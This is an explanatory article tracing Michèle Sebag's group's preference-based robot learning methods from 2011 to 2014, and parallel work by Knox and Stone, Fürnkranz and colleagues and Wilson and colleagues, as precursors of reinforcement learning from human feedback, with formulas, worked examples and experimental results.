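# Michèle Sebag's preference-learning work as a precursor to reinforcement learning from human feedback

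## Ranking a robot's behaviour instead of writing a reward: the 2011 method

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgments of its behaviour instead of a numerical score that a programmer would have to write in advance. The name now refers mostly to the training of large language models, the systems behind chatbots, but the idea is older. Robotics researchers worked on it in the early 2010s as preference-based reinforcement learning, in which comparisons between behaviours replace the numerical reward. Riad Akrour, who wrote a doctoral thesis on the subject, treats the two names as synonyms in a talk, *Programming Markovian Policies by Human Feedback* (2024). In the same talk, he lists a 2017 paper by Christiano and colleagues, "Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences", among the first to apply the approach to deep neural networks.

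Akrour's thesis came out of TAO, a research group at Orsay, near Paris. Michèle Sebag, a machine-learning researcher at the French national research organisation CNRS, and Marc Schoenauer, a specialist in evolutionary computation at the computer-science institute Inria, founded TAO in 2003, according to Sebag's biography at the Orsay laboratory LRI. Akrour began a doctorate with both of them in November 2010, and in September 2011 the three presented their first method at a European machine-learning conference in Athens. The method, described in *Preference-Based Policy Learning* (Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, 2011), trained simulated robots using only rankings of what the robots had done. At the same conference, Cheng and colleagues presented *Preference-Based Policy Iteration* (2011), which brought preferences into reinforcement learning in a different way.

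### Rewards, demonstrations and swarms

A policy is a rule for choosing an agent's action in each situation. When a robot follows a policy, the record of the situations it meets and the actions it takes is called a trajectory. Reinforcement learning searches for a good policy by trial and error. It requires a reward function, which gives each situation or action a numerical score, and the agent tries to maximise the total score over time. Later rewards usually count for a little less than earlier ones. If r₀, r₁, r₂ are the rewards at successive moments and γ is a number below 1, the value of a policy is the expected sum r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + ….

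For many tasks, writing a reward function is hard even for people who do the task well. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gave the example of highway driving. A driver keeps a safe distance, stays far from pedestrians, holds a reasonable speed and perhaps slightly prefers the middle lane. A reward function must give each of these an exact weight, and Abbeel and Ng, though competent drivers, did not believe they could choose the weights with confidence. In practice, engineers adjust the weights until the behaviour looks right. According to Akrour's talk, a slight change in the reward can produce a large change in behaviour, so this adjustment is often trial and error.

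In inverse reinforcement learning, an expert demonstrates the task and an algorithm infers a reward function that would explain the demonstration. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell pointed out in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) that many reward functions fit any given behaviour. A reward that is the same everywhere makes every policy equally good, including the expert's. Abbeel and Ng used a margin to choose among reward functions. They described each situation by hand-chosen features, such as whether the car has just hit another car, and took the reward to be a weighted sum of those features. Their algorithm looks for the weights under which the expert outperforms every policy found so far by the widest margin, then computes the best policy for those weights and adds it to the list. It repeats these steps until no weights separate the expert from the earlier policies by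 more than a small amount.

All of this assumes an expert who can perform the task, but the Orsay group was working on robot swarms, where no such expert exists. The European Union's Symbrion project, which funded Akrour, aimed at large swarms of small robots that could dock with one another and share energy. A swarm's designer knows what the swarm should achieve, but that does not determine what each robot should do. Akrour and colleagues compared the problem to designing the behaviour of an ant so that the colony accomplishes a given task. Because the goal is defined only for the swarm, there is no reward to write for the individual robot. An expert cannot demonstrate the right behaviour either, because they cannot take the place of one robot among many and usually do not know what the right behaviour would be.

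They did not see simulation as a solution either, because the computation needed to simulate a swarm grows faster than the number of robots, and cheap robots differ from one another through manufacturing tolerances, so simulated results carry over poorly to the real machines. Working without a simulator rules out Abbeel and Ng's algorithm, which has to solve a complete reinforcement-learning problem at every round and so in practice needs a model of how the world responds. It also rules out features such as the distance from the robot to its target, which a robot with a few short-range sensors cannot measure.

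A person can still watch two runs and tell which is better. In a set of lecture slides, *Robotic modelling of the teacher's values and mistakes*, Sebag (2013) ordered the approaches in the field by what each needs from a person. Standard reinforcement learning needs a reward function, inverse reinforcement learning needs a demonstration of optimal behaviour, and preference-based learning needs a knowledgeable teacher, who is "only required to know whether there is a progress". Akrour's talk brings out another advantage of preferences over demonstrations, which suit tasks that people already know how to solve and leave the machine little room to find a solution nobody has thought of.

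### The loop

Preference-based Policy Learning, as the group named its method, goes round a loop of four steps:

1. The robot demonstrates a policy by running it for a fixed number of time steps.
2. The expert ranks the run against the earlier ones.
3. From all the rankings so far, an algorithm fits a utility function, a score for behaviour inferred from the person's comparisons. The 2011 paper calls it a "policy return estimate".
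4. The robot generates new policies, tries them out unobserved, and uses the utility function to pick one to demonstrate next.

In the 2011 version, the expert ranks each new run against all the previous ones, so t runs yield t(t − 1)/2 pairwise constraints. *APRIL* (Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, 2012) restates the method with the expert comparing each new run only with the best one so far, which is closer to what a person would put up with.

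The group limited itself to between a few dozen and a couple of hundred rankings. With so little data, the method depends heavily on how the algorithm describes a run. The robot's policy was a small neural network with 121 weights. Those weights determine everything the robot does, but they are a poor description for learning the expert's preferences, because the expert judges behaviour, and behaviour does not vary smoothly with the weights. A tiny change in them can make the robot turn right instead of left at an obstacle, which changes the rest of the run, so two networks with almost identical weights may deserve very different scores.

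### From sensor logs to a score

The group described each run using the robot's own sensor readings and motor commands, which the robot logs at every time step as one list of numbers. A simple clustering procedure then goes through the log. If a new entry differs from every stored entry by more than a threshold ε on at least one channel, the procedure stores it as the centre of a new cluster; otherwise, it assigns the entry to an existing cluster. Each cluster thus represents a type of situation, such as "something close on the left while moving forward", although nobody labels it. The run is summarised as a histogram of the fraction of time the robot spent in each cluster. If a later run produces new clusters, the older histograms get a zero for them.

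The utility function is a weighted sum over the histogram. Writing μ for the histogram and w for the list of weights, the score of a run is ⟨w, μ⟩, meaning each fraction of time multiplied by the weight of its cluster, all added up. To find the weights the group used a ranking support vector machine, a technique that comes from web search. Joachims (2002), in *Optimizing Search Engines using Clickthrough Data*, had noticed that a user who skips the second link and clicks the third has given no absolute verdict on either page, but has probably revealed that the third looked more relevant than the second. Joachims turned such pairs into a fitting problem, which the Orsay group applied to robot runs:

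minimise ½‖w‖² + C Σ ξᵢⱼ

subject to ⟨w, μᵢ⟩ − ⟨w, μⱼ⟩ ≥ 1 − ξᵢⱼ and ξᵢⱼ ≥ 0, for every pair in which the expert ranked run i above run j.

The constraint requires the preferred run to score at least one point more than the other. The slack ξᵢⱼ is the amount by which a pair falls short of this, and the constant C sets how heavily shortfalls are penalised. The term ½‖w‖² favours the smallest weights that satisfy the rankings, which separates the runs by the widest margin. This is nearly the same computation as Abbeel and Ng's margin step. The main difference is that they averaged the features over a set of expert demonstrations and looked for weights that scored this average above every policy the machine had found, while here the machine produces every run and the person only ranks them.

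A small example shows how the weights come out. Suppose there are three clusters, which an onlooker might describe as pressing against a wall, turning, and driving through open space. Run A has the histogram (0.7, 0.3, 0) and run B has (0.2, 0.3, 0.5), and the expert prefers B. The difference B − A is (−0.5, 0, 0.5). With a hard margin, meaning that no slack is allowed, the smallest weights that put B a full point ahead are w = (−1, 0, 1). Run A then scores −0.7 and run B scores 0.3. Time against the wall has become bad and time in the open good, while turning has a weight of zero because the two runs did equally much of it. (With slack allowed and C = 1, the same formula gives weights half as large and the same order.)

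Because the histogram records fractions of time, a run's score is also the average, over its time steps, of the weight of the cluster the robot was in. Ranking whole runs has therefore produced something much like a reward for single moments. Akrour and colleagues noted that the weights put a value on individual sensorimotor states, and that the robot could compute the score on board and so assess itself, but they did not use the weights as a reward for a reinforcement-learning algorithm. They also warned against treating a weight as a lasting measure of worth, because it reflects only what distinguished good runs from bad among those the expert had seen. A cluster that counted in a run's favour early in training can lose its value later.

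### Searching for the next run

The utility function gives zero weight to any cluster that no demonstrated run has visited, because the rankings contain no information about it. For example, a new run D might have the histogram (0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.6), where the fourth cluster is new. D spends most of its time in a cluster the expert has never seen, and it scores 0.1, less than B's 0.3. A robot that followed the score alone would keep showing variations of B.

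The method therefore adds a bonus for diversity, which it measures by comparing the clusters two runs visited. If n₁ clusters appear only in one run, n₂ only in the other and m in both, the diversity is (n₁ + n₂ − m) / √((n₁ + m)(n₂ + m)). This equals −1 when the two runs visited exactly the same clusters. A candidate's bonus is its diversity relative to the most similar run in the archive, multiplied by a factor α. In the example, a repeat of B gets 0.3 − α, while D, which shares three of its four clusters with B, gets about 0.1 − 0.58α, so D wins once α is above roughly 0.47. The method raises α when a new demonstration improves on what came before and lowers it when one fails to.

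This balance between score and novelty was a rule of thumb, which the group's 2012 paper replaced with a criterion for choosing what to show the expert. The method used evolutionary search, Schoenauer's field. It could not use gradient methods because the score depended on the robot's behaviour, and no formula gave that behaviour from the network's weights. In each round, the robot made seven random variations of its current best network, ran each one to obtain a histogram, and kept the network with the highest score plus novelty bonus. After several rounds, it showed the winner to the expert.

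Most random networks do nothing interesting, and two dull runs are hard to rank, so the group chose the first two demonstrations carefully. The first was the random policy that spread its time most evenly over many clusters, and the second was the one that differed most from the first.

### The experiments

In these experiments, a simulated user answered the comparison queries instead of a human expert. It was a program that based its answers on a known score. Although the lack of a good simulator was the reason for the method, the group did all the runs in a simulator, Roborobo, which it chose so that others could reproduce the results. Its developers describe it in *Roborobo! a Fast Robot Simulator for Swarm and Collective Robotics* (2013) as a compromise between realism and speed. The robot had eight infrared sensors with a range of 6 cm, and the group averaged every result over 41 independent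 runs of the algorithm.

In the main test, the robot had to cross a maze to a zone at the far end. Its short-range sensors could not distinguish between places away from the walls. The simulated user preferred whichever run came closer to the goal or got there sooner, and declared a tie when the difference was small. With the learned utility, the robot reached the zone after 39 demonstrations on average. The same evolutionary search needed 140 when the user judged the candidates directly, without a learned utility.

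In a harder task, two robots running the same policy had to explore an arena while staying near each other. The simulated user counted the tiles that either robot explored while the two were close together. Under most policies, the robots wander and seldom meet, and their sensors barely distinguish another robot from an obstacle. The speed-up on this task was about tenfold.

The group also used the maze to test the histogram. They fitted the utility function to the network's 121 weights instead, keeping the rest of the method the same, and the advantage over direct judgment disappeared. This is probably the most instructive result in the paper, because it shows that the ranking algorithm helped only when the description of a run captured what the user was judging.

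Carefully choosing the first two demonstrations made no real difference after the first few steps, and in the two-robot task it may have done some harm towards the end. The group also compared its method with novelty search, which ignores the goal and always picks the candidate least like the previous ones. On a four-by-four grid, where the task was to reach the opposite corner and stay there, novelty search was faster because the grid is so small that plain exploration soon covers it. It found an optimal policy at about the 20th demonstration, compared with the 30th for the preference method. But novelty search then moved on to different behaviour and found only two optimal policies in the first 100 steps, while the preference method found about 25. In the maze and the arena, where there is far more to explore, novelty search did worse than direct judgment by the user.

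The headline figures count the runs shown to the expert, who may need several comparisons to rank each one. Placing a 39th run in an ordered list of 38, for example, can take six. The figures also leave out the robot's own time. In the maze, it tried seven variations in each of ten rounds between one demonstration and the next, so 39 demonstrations imply some 2,600 runs that nobody watched, each of 2,000 time steps. That is manageable in a simulator, but on physical robots, for which the method was intended, it means wear and a good deal of waiting, even if it still spares the expert from watching them.

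A larger gap is that the user was simulated. A simulated user always identifies the better run, except where the programmers built in ties, and it never loses interest. As late as 2024, Akrour remarked that most work on preference-based reinforcement learning still relied on simulated users, and that little was known about how well they matched real ones.

The group proved convergence only for a toy problem called RiverSwim, in which an agent moves left or right along a row of N cells and has to reach the far end. They showed that each attempt at a new policy has a probability of at least 1/(eN), with e ≈ 2.718, of producing one that gets exactly one cell further, and that the method will then select that policy as long as α is small enough. For a row of ten cells, this means an average of at most about 27 attempts per cell gained. The proof relies on progress having a single direction, which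 is not the case in the maze or the arena.

Akrour and colleagues named the histogram as the main limitation, because the number of clusters grows exponentially with the precision of the clustering. The robot logged ten channels (eight sensors and two motors). If all ten varied independently, halving ε could multiply the number of clusters by about a thousand. Real sensor readings are correlated, so the growth is slower, but the group still used a coarse threshold and kept to fewer than 1,000 clusters. The method could not have handled a camera in place of the eight infrared sensors, at least without some way of compressing the image first.

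They also questioned whether whole trajectories were the right unit of comparison. They wrote that what an expert likes or dislikes "might be a fragment of the policy trajectory, more than the entire trajectory". A ranking of two long runs does not show which moments decided the expert's preference, and the histogram cannot recover them because it discards the order of events. They left this problem for later work.

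## Choosing what to ask and allowing for mistakes: the 2012 and 2014 methods

The Orsay group's next two methods addressed two weaknesses of the first, which chose demonstrations by a rule of thumb and made no real allowance for the expert's mistakes. In 2012, APRIL (Active Preference-learning based Reinforcement Learning) replaced the rule of thumb with a criterion from research on recommender systems. In 2014 the group, now with Jean-Christophe Souplet as a fourth author, published Programming by Feedback, which estimates a person's utility function assuming that some of their answers are wrong.

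### Expected utility of selection

The 2011 method fitted a single list of weights to the expert's rankings. With hundreds of clusters in a histogram and only a few dozen comparisons, many other lists fit the expert's answers equally well, and they can disagree sharply about a run the expert has not seen. APRIL therefore considers all of them. It values a candidate run by what the expert will have after seeing it, which is the better of the candidate and the best run so far:

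EUS(u) = average over w of max(⟨w, u⟩, ⟨w, u\*⟩)

Here u is the candidate's histogram, u\* is the histogram of the best run so far, and the average covers every list of weights w that agrees with the expert's answers. This quantity is the expected utility of selection.

Suppose that only two utility functions remain, equally likely, and that the best run so far scores 0.4 under both. Candidate A scores 0.5 under both, while candidate B scores 0.9 under the first and 0.1 under the second. Both candidates average 0.5, so a method that used only the expected score would rank them equally. But if the second function is the true one, the expert will reject B and keep the old run. B's expected utility of selection is therefore (0.9 + 0.4)/2 = 0.65, compared with 0.5 for A. Asking about B also reveals which function is right, because the expert would prefer B to the old run only under the first.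 Asking about A would reveal nothing, because the expert would prefer A to the old run under either function.

The criterion comes from Viappiani and Boutilier (2010), in *Optimal Bayesian Recommendation Sets and Myopically Optimal Choice Query Sets*. (Paolo Viappiani was later an examiner of Akrour's thesis, *Robust Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2014).) They were studying systems that show a customer several products at once. Such a system should include something the customer will like and learn from what the customer picks. In a summary of their results, *Recommendation Sets and Choice Queries*, Viappiani and Boutilier (2011) explain that one set can serve both aims. If customers always pick what they truly prefer, the set with the highest expected utility of selection is also the best question to ask, at least for a system that plans one question ahead. A good set has to cover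 the different tastes the customer might have, and this variety makes the choice informative.

The result also greatly reduces computation. To calculate a question's value directly, a program has to find the best recommendation after every possible answer. With a catalogue of 506 products, an exact search of this kind took two weeks, while a local search that used the equivalence took a twentieth of a second.

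APRIL always compares a new run with the best one so far, so the expert has half as much to watch, but the question is somewhat less useful. In the example, showing A and B together would have an expected utility of selection of (0.9 + 0.5)/2 = 0.7, compared with 0.65 for showing B with the old run.

Averaging over all consistent weights is intractable with so many clusters, so Akrour and colleagues made two approximations. For each candidate, APRIL solves the ranking problem twice, once with the extra constraint that the expert prefers the candidate to the best run and once with the opposite constraint. The two solutions, w⁺ and w⁻, stand in for the averages over the weights that would lead to each answer. APRIL also needs to know how likely each answer is. The quantity F that the support vector machine minimises is large when the constraints leave little room for a solution, so 1/F serves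 as a rough measure of probability. The criterion becomes

⟨w⁺, u⟩ / F(w⁺) + ⟨w⁻, u\*⟩ / F(w⁻),

averaged over several runs of the candidate policy.

This also serves the same purpose as the old novelty bonus. In the earlier example, the 2011 utility function gave no weight to the unseen cluster where run D spent most of its time. If the ranking problem includes the assumption that the expert prefers D to B, the smallest weights that satisfy it are (−1.5, −0.5, 0.5, 1.5). The unseen cluster now has the highest weight, and D scores 0.8 against −0.2 for B.

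The approximations lack the guarantees that Viappiani and Boutilier proved, so the group tested them on artificial data with 1,000 random points and a hidden utility function, in 10 to 100 dimensions. They came close to a brute-force estimate based on 10,000 sampled lists of weights. As the number of dimensions grew, they did less well and their advantage over choosing points at random shrank. This is a reason for caution, because a robot's histogram can have several hundred clusters.

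### Fifteen answers against one demonstration

The group then tested APRIL on two standard problems, again with a simulated user, and averaged the results over 101 repetitions. In the mountain-car problem, a car has to reach the top of a mountain. The simulated user preferred the run that reached the top sooner or, if neither did, the one that came closer. In the cancer-treatment problem, the policy sets a drug dose every month for a year. A higher dose shrinks the tumour but raises toxicity, and the user preferred the run that ended with the lower sum of tumour size and toxicity.

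On both problems, APRIL matched inverse reinforcement learning after about 15 comparisons. Inverse reinforcement learning needed 7 iterations for the mountain car and 2 for the cancer treatment, but it started from an expert demonstration, which according to Sebag's 2013 slides was the best of 1,000 trajectories. Each comparison gives at most one bit, and Sebag concluded that demonstrating the target behaviour is worth about 15 bits of feedback.

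That exchange rate probably makes preferences look somewhat better than they are, because inverse reinforcement learning normally works with features designed by an expert, and here it had only the automatically generated clusters. Akrour and colleagues blamed this for its slower progress on the mountain car, where each run stopped at the summit, so no cluster represented the goal itself. Sebag's slides give more direct evidence for the new criterion, showing that APRIL clearly outperformed the 2011 method on the cancer problem. CMA-ES, a general-purpose evolutionary optimiser, never caught up on either problem.

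### Judges who make mistakes

APRIL still assumed that the expert's answers were correct, but in 2013 the group reported that this assumption had failed on a physical robot. In *On-board Robot Interactive Training*, Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag used an e-puck, a small robot with a low-resolution camera. It had to drive up to a second robot, whose lights were on, as if to dock with it. They reduced the camera image to 16 states (five distances times three directions, plus "nothing in sight") and gave the robot five actions. After each run of 80 time steps, a judge touched the front sensors if the run was better than the best so far, the back sensors if it was worse, and the side sensors if it was neither. They added the third answer because two runs are sometimes equally bad.

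The three authors were the judges, and this is the only experiment from 2011 to 2014 for which the group clearly reports human judges. After five comparisons, all five repetitions had produced a policy that reached the goal. In one repetition, the judge mistakenly preferred a run that spent much less time at the goal. The weight of "nothing in sight" rose above all the others and the robot went astray, but it recovered one comparison later.

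A simulated test in the same paper went less well. The task was to reach a particular square in a grid of 25, and in a quarter of the repetitions the system had still not learned to do this after 60 comparisons. The group attributed this partly to its method of computation and partly to the simulated user, which preferred early arrival but gave no credit for staying at the goal. They concluded that a judge has to be able to tell good from very good, as well as bad from very bad.

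The 2013 papers introduced a model of the user's mistakes that Programming by Feedback then adopted. Let z be the true difference in utility between the better run and the worse one. If z is at least as large as a threshold d, the user always answers correctly. If it is smaller, the probability of a correct answer is

(d + z) / (2d).

With z = 1 and d = 2, this probability is 3/4. It is 1/2 when the two runs are equally good and rises linearly to 1 as the gap between them approaches d.

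Nobody knows a user's threshold in advance, and Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, in *Interactive Robot Education*, argued against assuming that it stays fixed. With a fixed threshold, one unusually bad mistake could keep the robot from identifying preferences that were otherwise consistent. People also change their minds, and several users may take turns. The group therefore let d take a new value for each answer, anywhere between 0 and a maximum M with equal probability. Averaging over d gives

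½ + (z / 2M)(1 + ln(M / z)).

For z = 1 and M = 2, the result is about 0.92. It is higher than 3/4 because half of the possible thresholds lie below the gap, and for those the user makes no mistakes. The model's only setting, M, is the largest utility gap the user could get wrong, so it has the advantage of being in the same units as utility. A common alternative, the Bradley–Terry model, turns the difference between two scores into the probability that a person prefers one option. Christiano and colleagues later combined it with a constant rate of error.

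The system starts by treating all directions of the weight list as equally likely. After each answer, it multiplies each list's probability by the probability that a user with those weights would give that answer. An answer that conflicts with a list makes the list less likely, but rules it out only if the gap is M or more. The group proved that errors lower the expected utility of selection of any pair by at most about M/20. The system could therefore choose each new run as if the next answer would be correct, and allow for mistakes only when learning from the answer.

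### From weights to rewards

The search for the next policy also changed. Instead of scoring random variations of a neural network, the newer method proceeds as follows:

1. Draw a list of weights at random from those the system considers likely.
2. Compute the policy that is best for those weights.
3. Average the likely weight lists under which this policy beats the best run so far.
4. Compute the best policy for that average, and repeat from step 3 until the expected utility of selection stops rising.

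The method repeats the whole procedure from several random draws and keeps the best result. *Interactive Robot Education* points out that when the task has few states, as with the e-puck, each state's weight can serve as its reward, so a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm can do steps 2 and 4. This addresses a limitation of the 2011 method, which learned something very like a reward but used it only to rank candidates.

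In exchange, the system needs a model of what each action does. The group supplied one by hand for the e-puck and estimated others from random trials. Requiring a model is a retreat from the original plan for robot swarms, in which none was available.

Akrour, Schoenauer and colleagues (2014), in *Programming by Feedback*, reported how many comparisons the finished method needed:

| Task | Repetitions | Comparisons needed |
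|---|---|---|
| Cartpole: balance a pole on a moving cart | 48 | 2 |
| Bicycle: keep a simulated bicycle upright | 21 | 15 |
| Grid world: reach the best of 25 squares | 21 | about 30 |
| Nao robot: reach a pose, 13 states | 5 | 10 |
| Nao robot: reach a pose, 20 states | 5 | 24 |

A rival method that Wilson and colleagues published in 2012 needed about 15 queries for the cartpole and 20 for the bicycle. In the table, the grid world is harder than the bicycle, even though it has only 25 squares, again because of how each run was described. For the cartpole, Sebag's group summarised each run with nine features, one of them centred close to the balanced position, so the system only had to discover that this feature mattered. In the grid world, they described each run by the time spent in each square. This description doesn't show that neighbouring squares are related, so the system had to learn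 the value of each one almost separately.

The Nao is a humanoid robot 58 cm tall, and the task was to reach a given pose, such as a raised hand, with three available actions and runs of ten steps. In the easier version, five actions were enough. A program stood in for the user in the grid world and the cartpole task, but Akrour and colleagues do not state whether a person or a program judged the Nao. They wrote that the experiment confirmed the feasibility of teaching simple behaviours "in a matter of minutes", which suggests a person without establishing it. (Sebag's slides from that year give slightly different figures, 12 and 25 comparisons.)

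A programmer could easily have written down the goals of all these tasks. A planner given the target pose and the same model of the Nao's movements would have needed no comparisons. The experiments show how quickly the method finds an unstated goal, but they don't test how well it handles goals that are hard to state.

### Underrating the user

In the grid world, the group set the simulated user's M and the M assumed by the system separately, using values of 0.25, 0.5 and 1. A higher M means a less reliable user. Learning speed depended mainly on the user's actual reliability. Surprisingly, the user also made more mistakes when the system assumed a higher M, even when the user's own M stayed the same.

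A system that expects many mistakes causes more of them through the questions it asks. It adjusts its estimate only slightly after each answer, so it improves slowly and keeps showing pairs of mediocre runs with nearly the same utility. Those are the pairs a user is most likely to get wrong. With a threshold of 0.25, for example, a user picks the better run 90% of the time when the gap in utility is 0.2 but only 60% of the time when it is 0.05. The wrong answers then slow the learning further. Sebag, Akrour and Schoenauer (2015) noted in *Learning with the human in the loop* that there are "no psychological effects" here, since the user is "a simulated expert". Conversely, a system that rightly relies on a competent user soon has better runs to show, and the user's error rate falls. The group called this pattern a "cumulative (dis)advantage".

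In *Programmation*, a talk to French researchers, Sebag (2015) asked whether it is better to trust a mildly competent person or mildly distrust a competent one. In the simulations, trust worked better in the short run. Akrour, Schoenauer and colleagues were more guarded on their conference poster, writing that the computer must trust the expert "to a limited extent".

The experiments cannot show where that limit lies, because the assumed M was never lower than the real one. The group measured only the effect of trusting a user too little. Trusting a user too much could do severe harm under this model, because if the user gets a pair wrong whose gap is larger than the assumed M, the probability of the true weights drops to zero and no later answer can raise it.

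The result also depends on the plausible premise that people err more when the options are close. Human users might well react more strongly than the simulated one. Akrour and colleagues expected people who see little return for their effort to become discouraged and answer less consistently, which would make a bad start worse.

### Sebag's third age of programming

In talks in 2014 and 2015, Sebag presented this research as a new way of programming computers. By her account, programmers in the 1970s wrote specifications, using formal languages and theorem proving. The 1990s brought programming by examples, in which machine learning extracts the rule from data, and the 2010s brought interactive learning and optimisation, in which the computer proposes something and a person responds. This third approach was meant to handle goals that people cannot specify fully and conditions that change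 after the program is finished. She traced it back to a 1996 project on blending coffee, which relied on tasters because nobody could write a formula for good taste.

As the demands on the person fall, the machine has to do more. Sebag's 2013 slides ended the list of what reinforcement learning needs with a "knowledgeable and moderately reliable teacher". *Machine learning and the expert in the loop* (Sebag, 2014) required only "a teacher", but the machine now had to infer the person's utility function, choose what to demonstrate and allow for mistakes.

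Sebag took the idea from Alan Turing, who in 1950 had looked for something faster than writing programs by hand. Turing suggested that one could organise an intelligent machine with only two inputs, "one for pleasure or reward, and the other for pain or punishment". In Sebag's version, "it's better" serves as the pleasure and "it's worse" as the pain. In her slides, she described the practical attraction as "No need to debug if you can just say: No!"

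However, a "no" does not identify what was wrong. In the 2014 paper, the group returned to a problem it had raised in 2011, that a person may dislike only a fragment of a long run. The group proposed that a future system might identify the fragments and ask about them directly: "what is it that you don't like, my dancing or my running?"

A more basic difficulty is that people's preferences often do not exist beforehand and "are constructed on the fly", according to the 2015 workshop slides, which cite the psychologist Daniel Kahneman. Programming by Feedback assumes that the user's answers reflect a true list of weights. Its threshold varies from one answer to the next, which helps it tolerate lapses and some changes of mind, but it still combines all the answers into an estimate of one fixed utility function.

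## Parallel work by Fürnkranz, Wilson and others, and the 2017 survey

Other researchers were also training machines on human judgments, and some had started before the Orsay group. In *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (2009), Knox and Stone, of the University of Texas at Austin, thought a trainer would probably demand more as the agent improved, so the same behaviour would earn less praise later. Their method, TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement), therefore adjusts its model of the trainer a little after every judgment.

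### Ratings of single actions

A TAMER trainer watches the agent and presses one key to approve and another to disapprove. The system learns to predict the trainer's rating of each action in each situation, and the agent takes the action with the highest predicted rating. TAMER does not add up future ratings the way a reinforcement-learning algorithm adds up rewards, because Knox and Stone assumed that the trainer had already considered an action's consequences. In the mountain-car problem, the agent acted about every 150 milliseconds, too fast for anyone to rate each action separately, so the system spread each rating over the actions taken 0.2 to 0.6 seconds earlier.

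The trainers were real people, and at least a quarter of them could not program. Nine of them taught agents to play Tetris, and by the third game their agents cleared about 66 lines on average. The best automatic methods had learned nothing by that point, but after thousands of games they cleared hundreds of thousands of lines. Most of the trainers stopped by the fifth game because they didn't think they could improve the agent further.

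If Knox and Stone were right that people's standards rise over time, early and late ratings from an approval key mean different things. This should affect comparisons less, because a demanding person can still tell which of two runs is better.

### Learning to rank actions

At the 2011 conference in Athens, Cheng and colleagues raised a different objection to rewards. Weiwei Cheng and Eyke Hüllermeier worked in Marburg, and Johannes Fürnkranz and Sang-Hyeun Park in Darmstadt. They argued that in many tasks the numbers in a reward function are arbitrary, even when everyone agrees on which outcomes are better. (At the same conference, Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis (2011), in *Preference elicitation and inverse reinforcement learning*, recast the inference of rewards from demonstrations as a problem of finding out someone's preferences.)

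The German group of Fürnkranz, Hüllermeier and colleagues used another team's simulation of cancer treatment as the main example in the journal version of its work, *Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2012). That team had assigned a reward of −60 to a patient's death. This number has no medical basis, but it affects how much risk of death the learned treatment will accept in return for a smaller tumour. The team also had to choose four thresholds and eight scores, and noticed that these strongly influenced the results.

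In chess, by contrast, commentators already publish judgments without numbers. They mark moves with symbols from ?? for a blunder to !! for an excellent move, and use other symbols to show which side a position favours. The symbols rank moves and positions but do not show how far apart they are.

Fürnkranz and colleagues also allowed for pairs of outcomes that cannot be ranked. If one treatment leaves a smaller tumour and another is less toxic, a doctor may refuse to call either better. The researchers therefore needed a way to compare policies without averaging scores. They defined one policy as at least as good as another if, for every possible outcome, it is at least as likely to produce that outcome or something better.

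Suppose a treatment can end in death, in a cure without side effects, or in one of two intermediate results that cannot be ranked against each other. Policy P leads to death with probability 0.1, to each intermediate result with probability 0.2, and to the cure with probability 0.5. Policy Q leads to death with probability 0.4, to the first intermediate result with probability 0.4, to the second with probability 0.1, and to the cure with probability 0.1. The chance of getting at least the first intermediate result is 0.7 under P and 0.5 under Q. For the second, it is 0.7 under P and 0.2 under Q. P also makes the cure more likely, so it is the better policy, and this comparison does not require assigning a numerical value to death.

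The method itself, preference-based policy iteration, works with single actions:

1. Choose a sample of situations.
2. In each one, try every available action in a simulator, following the current policy afterwards. Repeat this several times, because chance affects the outcome.
3. Compare the results for each pair of actions, and record a preference wherever one action does significantly better.
4. From these preferences, train a model that ranks the available actions in any situation.
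5. Make the top-ranked action the new policy and start again.

The ranking model consists of a separate classifier for each pair of actions, so four actions require six classifiers. In a new situation, each classifier votes for one of its two actions, and the votes determine the order.

The group tested the method in two case studies. The first used numerical rewards so that the group could compare its method with an older one, which learns from a situation only if one action is significantly better than all the others. The tasks were balancing a pole on a cart and the mountain-car problem, with 3, 5, 9 or 17 actions. With nine strengths of push, neighbouring strengths have nearly the same effect, so one is seldom clearly better than all the rest, although a hard push to the left may still be clearly better than a hard push to the right. In the pole task with nine actions, the older method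 could use 27% of the sampled situations and the new one 78%. The older method succeeded less often as the number of actions grew, while the new one's success rate hardly changed.

The second study returned to the cancer simulation, with a choice of four doses each month for six months. Survival counted as better than death, and two deaths were incomparable. If the patient survived both treatments, one counted as better only if it was no worse on either final tumour size or peak toxicity. The group trained the policy on 1,000 simulated patients and tested it on 200 new ones. The policy led to a significantly lower death rate than any of the four fixed doses or random dosing. No random mixture of the fixed doses could beat it on both tumour size and toxicity.

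When the Orsay group tested APRIL on a version of this problem, its simulated user added tumour size and toxicity together. Adding them fixes how much extra toxicity a given reduction in tumour size justifies, which the German group wanted to avoid.

No person made any judgments in either case study. For each pair of doses in each sampled situation, the program compared ten pairs of simulated treatments. If each of the 1,000 patients supplied even one situation, every round of learning took 60,000 comparisons, which seems far too many for a person to make. The Orsay group aimed to need only a few dozen. The German method also needs a simulator that can start from any chosen situation, and Fürnkranz and colleagues acknowledged that this was a strong requirement.

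### Inferring the policy a person has in mind

Aaron Wilson, Alan Fern and Prasad Tadepalli of Oregon State University knew both of the 2011 papers and wanted to make the questions easier to answer. In *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries* (2012), they proposed showing the expert two short clips that begin in the same situation. Most clips lasted 10 or 20 time steps. Those for the bicycle task lasted 300, but that was only a few seconds of riding.

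Their method has no utility function. It assumes that the expert has a target policy in mind and prefers whichever clip looks more like what that policy would have done. Let d₁ and d₂ be the expected distances of the two clips from the target policy's behaviour, adding up the differences in situation and action at each time step. The probability that the expert prefers the first clip is then

Φ((d₂ − d₁) / σ),

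where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and σ sets how often the expert errs. If the distances are 2 and 3 and σ is 1, the expert picks the closer clip 84% of the time. After each answer, the system updates the probability of every candidate policy, much as Programming by Feedback later updated the probability of every list of weights.

The group tried two ways of choosing questions. The first draws two policies that are likely under the system's current estimate and asks about a situation in which they behave very differently. The second generates many possible questions and picks the one whose answer should change that estimate most. In the mountain-car problem, the second strategy did as well with 50 questions as random questions did with more than 500. It had little advantage on the bicycle, where bad riding is easy to recognise, or on a task in which a two-link robot learned to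 swing itself upright. In the robot task, even random questions identified the target policy after 25 answers.

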